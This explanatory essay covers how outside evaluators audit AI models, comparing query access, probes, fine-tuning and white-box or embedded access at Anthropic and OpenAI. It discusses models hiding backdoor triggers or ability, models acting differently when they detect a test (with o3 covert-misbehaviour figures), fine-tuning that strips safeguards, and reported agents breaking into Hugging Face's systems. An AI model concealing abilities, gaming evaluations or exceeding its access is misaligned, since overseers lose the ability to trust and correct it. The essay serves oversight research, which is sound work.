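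Attestation identifies the program but can't show what it will do. A model that refuses to help with break-ins except when the message mentions a lighthouse will have a hash as stable as any other model's, and so will a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. The attestation report also doesn't cover a guardrail or router on another machine unless the provider protects that machine too.

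### Separating the guardrail from the model

To learn which component refused, the tester can ask for refusal codes or, if the app hides them, for logs of the same requests. The logs should list every component that acted, because a guardrail may block an answer that was already a refusal.

Logs can't show what the model would have done with a request that a guardrail blocked. To find out, the tester needs an endpoint with the guardrail switched off, so that they can send the same requests to both versions. The tester also has to trust that both endpoints run the same model, which attestation could confirm.

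### Looking for hidden conditions inside the model

Activations may show that a model has detected a trigger or a test even when its answer doesn't mention either. The tester can train a probe on activations from prompts with and without the trigger or signs of a test, then run it on new prompts.

If only 10 of 10,000 prompts set off a trigger, a probe that correctly classifies 90% of both triggering and non-triggering prompts will raise more than 100 false alarms for each triggering prompt it catches. Correcting for this requires knowing the probe's error rates, and Srivastava's bound also depends on them. Measuring those rates requires examples of the trigger, but a tester who had examples could study the trigger with ordinary queries. The tester could plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and calibrate the probe on that, but a different trigger might leave different traces.

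Permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further, can also help, because training on a few correct answers may bring out an ability the model is concealing. In the auditing game, though, permission to train the models helped the blue team only slightly. Honest models also learn from correct answers, so a tester should give the same training to an honest model of similar ability. If the suspect model's score rises from 40% to 70% and the honest model's from 40% to 65%, the extra five points are weak evidence of concealment.

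Fine-tuning results are even harder to interpret for refusals. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of a model's safeguards. If a chatbot explains how to open the neighbour's door after such training, the tester learns that it had the necessary information, but not whether it would ever have helped without the training.

### The case for deeper access

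Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they often miss triggers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often don't match how it reached those decisions.

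An auditor with access to a model's weights, activations and gradients can search for failures directly and study how they arise. Gradients show how small changes to the input or weights would affect the output. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, code and the developer's test results.

Google took the opposite view when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for common behaviour, since a few hundred queries measure a chatbot's refusal rate better than reading its code could. But those queries would almost certainly miss behaviour triggered by a secret password. Someone reading the code around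 the model might find the trigger if a programmer had written it there. If training had put it in the weights, even complete access might not reveal it.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. A tester with ordinary query access can't make such edits.

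Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That goes beyond the evidence, since Anthropic described the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 as modest. Apollo also has a stake in its recommendations, because it would use the access it asks for. But its practical requests don't depend on that claim. It asks for raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions of models with fewer safeguards. In general, it wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own evaluators, including the ability to suppress a model's awareness of testing if the developer can do so.

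### What developers stand to lose

Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's guardrails, and a competitor could learn a lot from details of the model's training. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model but not copy its parameters. Apollo Research similarly proposes isolated environments for sensitive evaluations, but says that researchers still have to work out the technical details. It matters what evaluators can take out of such an environment, because with enough complete lists of logits they could reconstruct the model's last layer.

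Protecting the weights doesn't resolve every conflict over confidentiality. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

### What access evaluators have in late 2026

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how several developers went further in early 2026 and gave METR, a nonprofit, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. The developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

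In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

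OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced four assessors with more limited terms.

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will get relevant code, datasets and training results, and will be able to query versions of models saved during training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.
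- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and some internal evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not comparable to employee-like access.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
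- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

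Embedded evaluators can answer some questions that queries can't. For example, an evaluator who could read the routing code and the logs could check whether the company treats auditors' accounts differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because that behaviour arose earlier in development. But queries to an earlier version miss rare exceptions just as easily.

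Evaluators can also receive more material than they can read. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the public report describes no hidden behaviour, readers will know only that Transluce reported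 none in the released models it tested.
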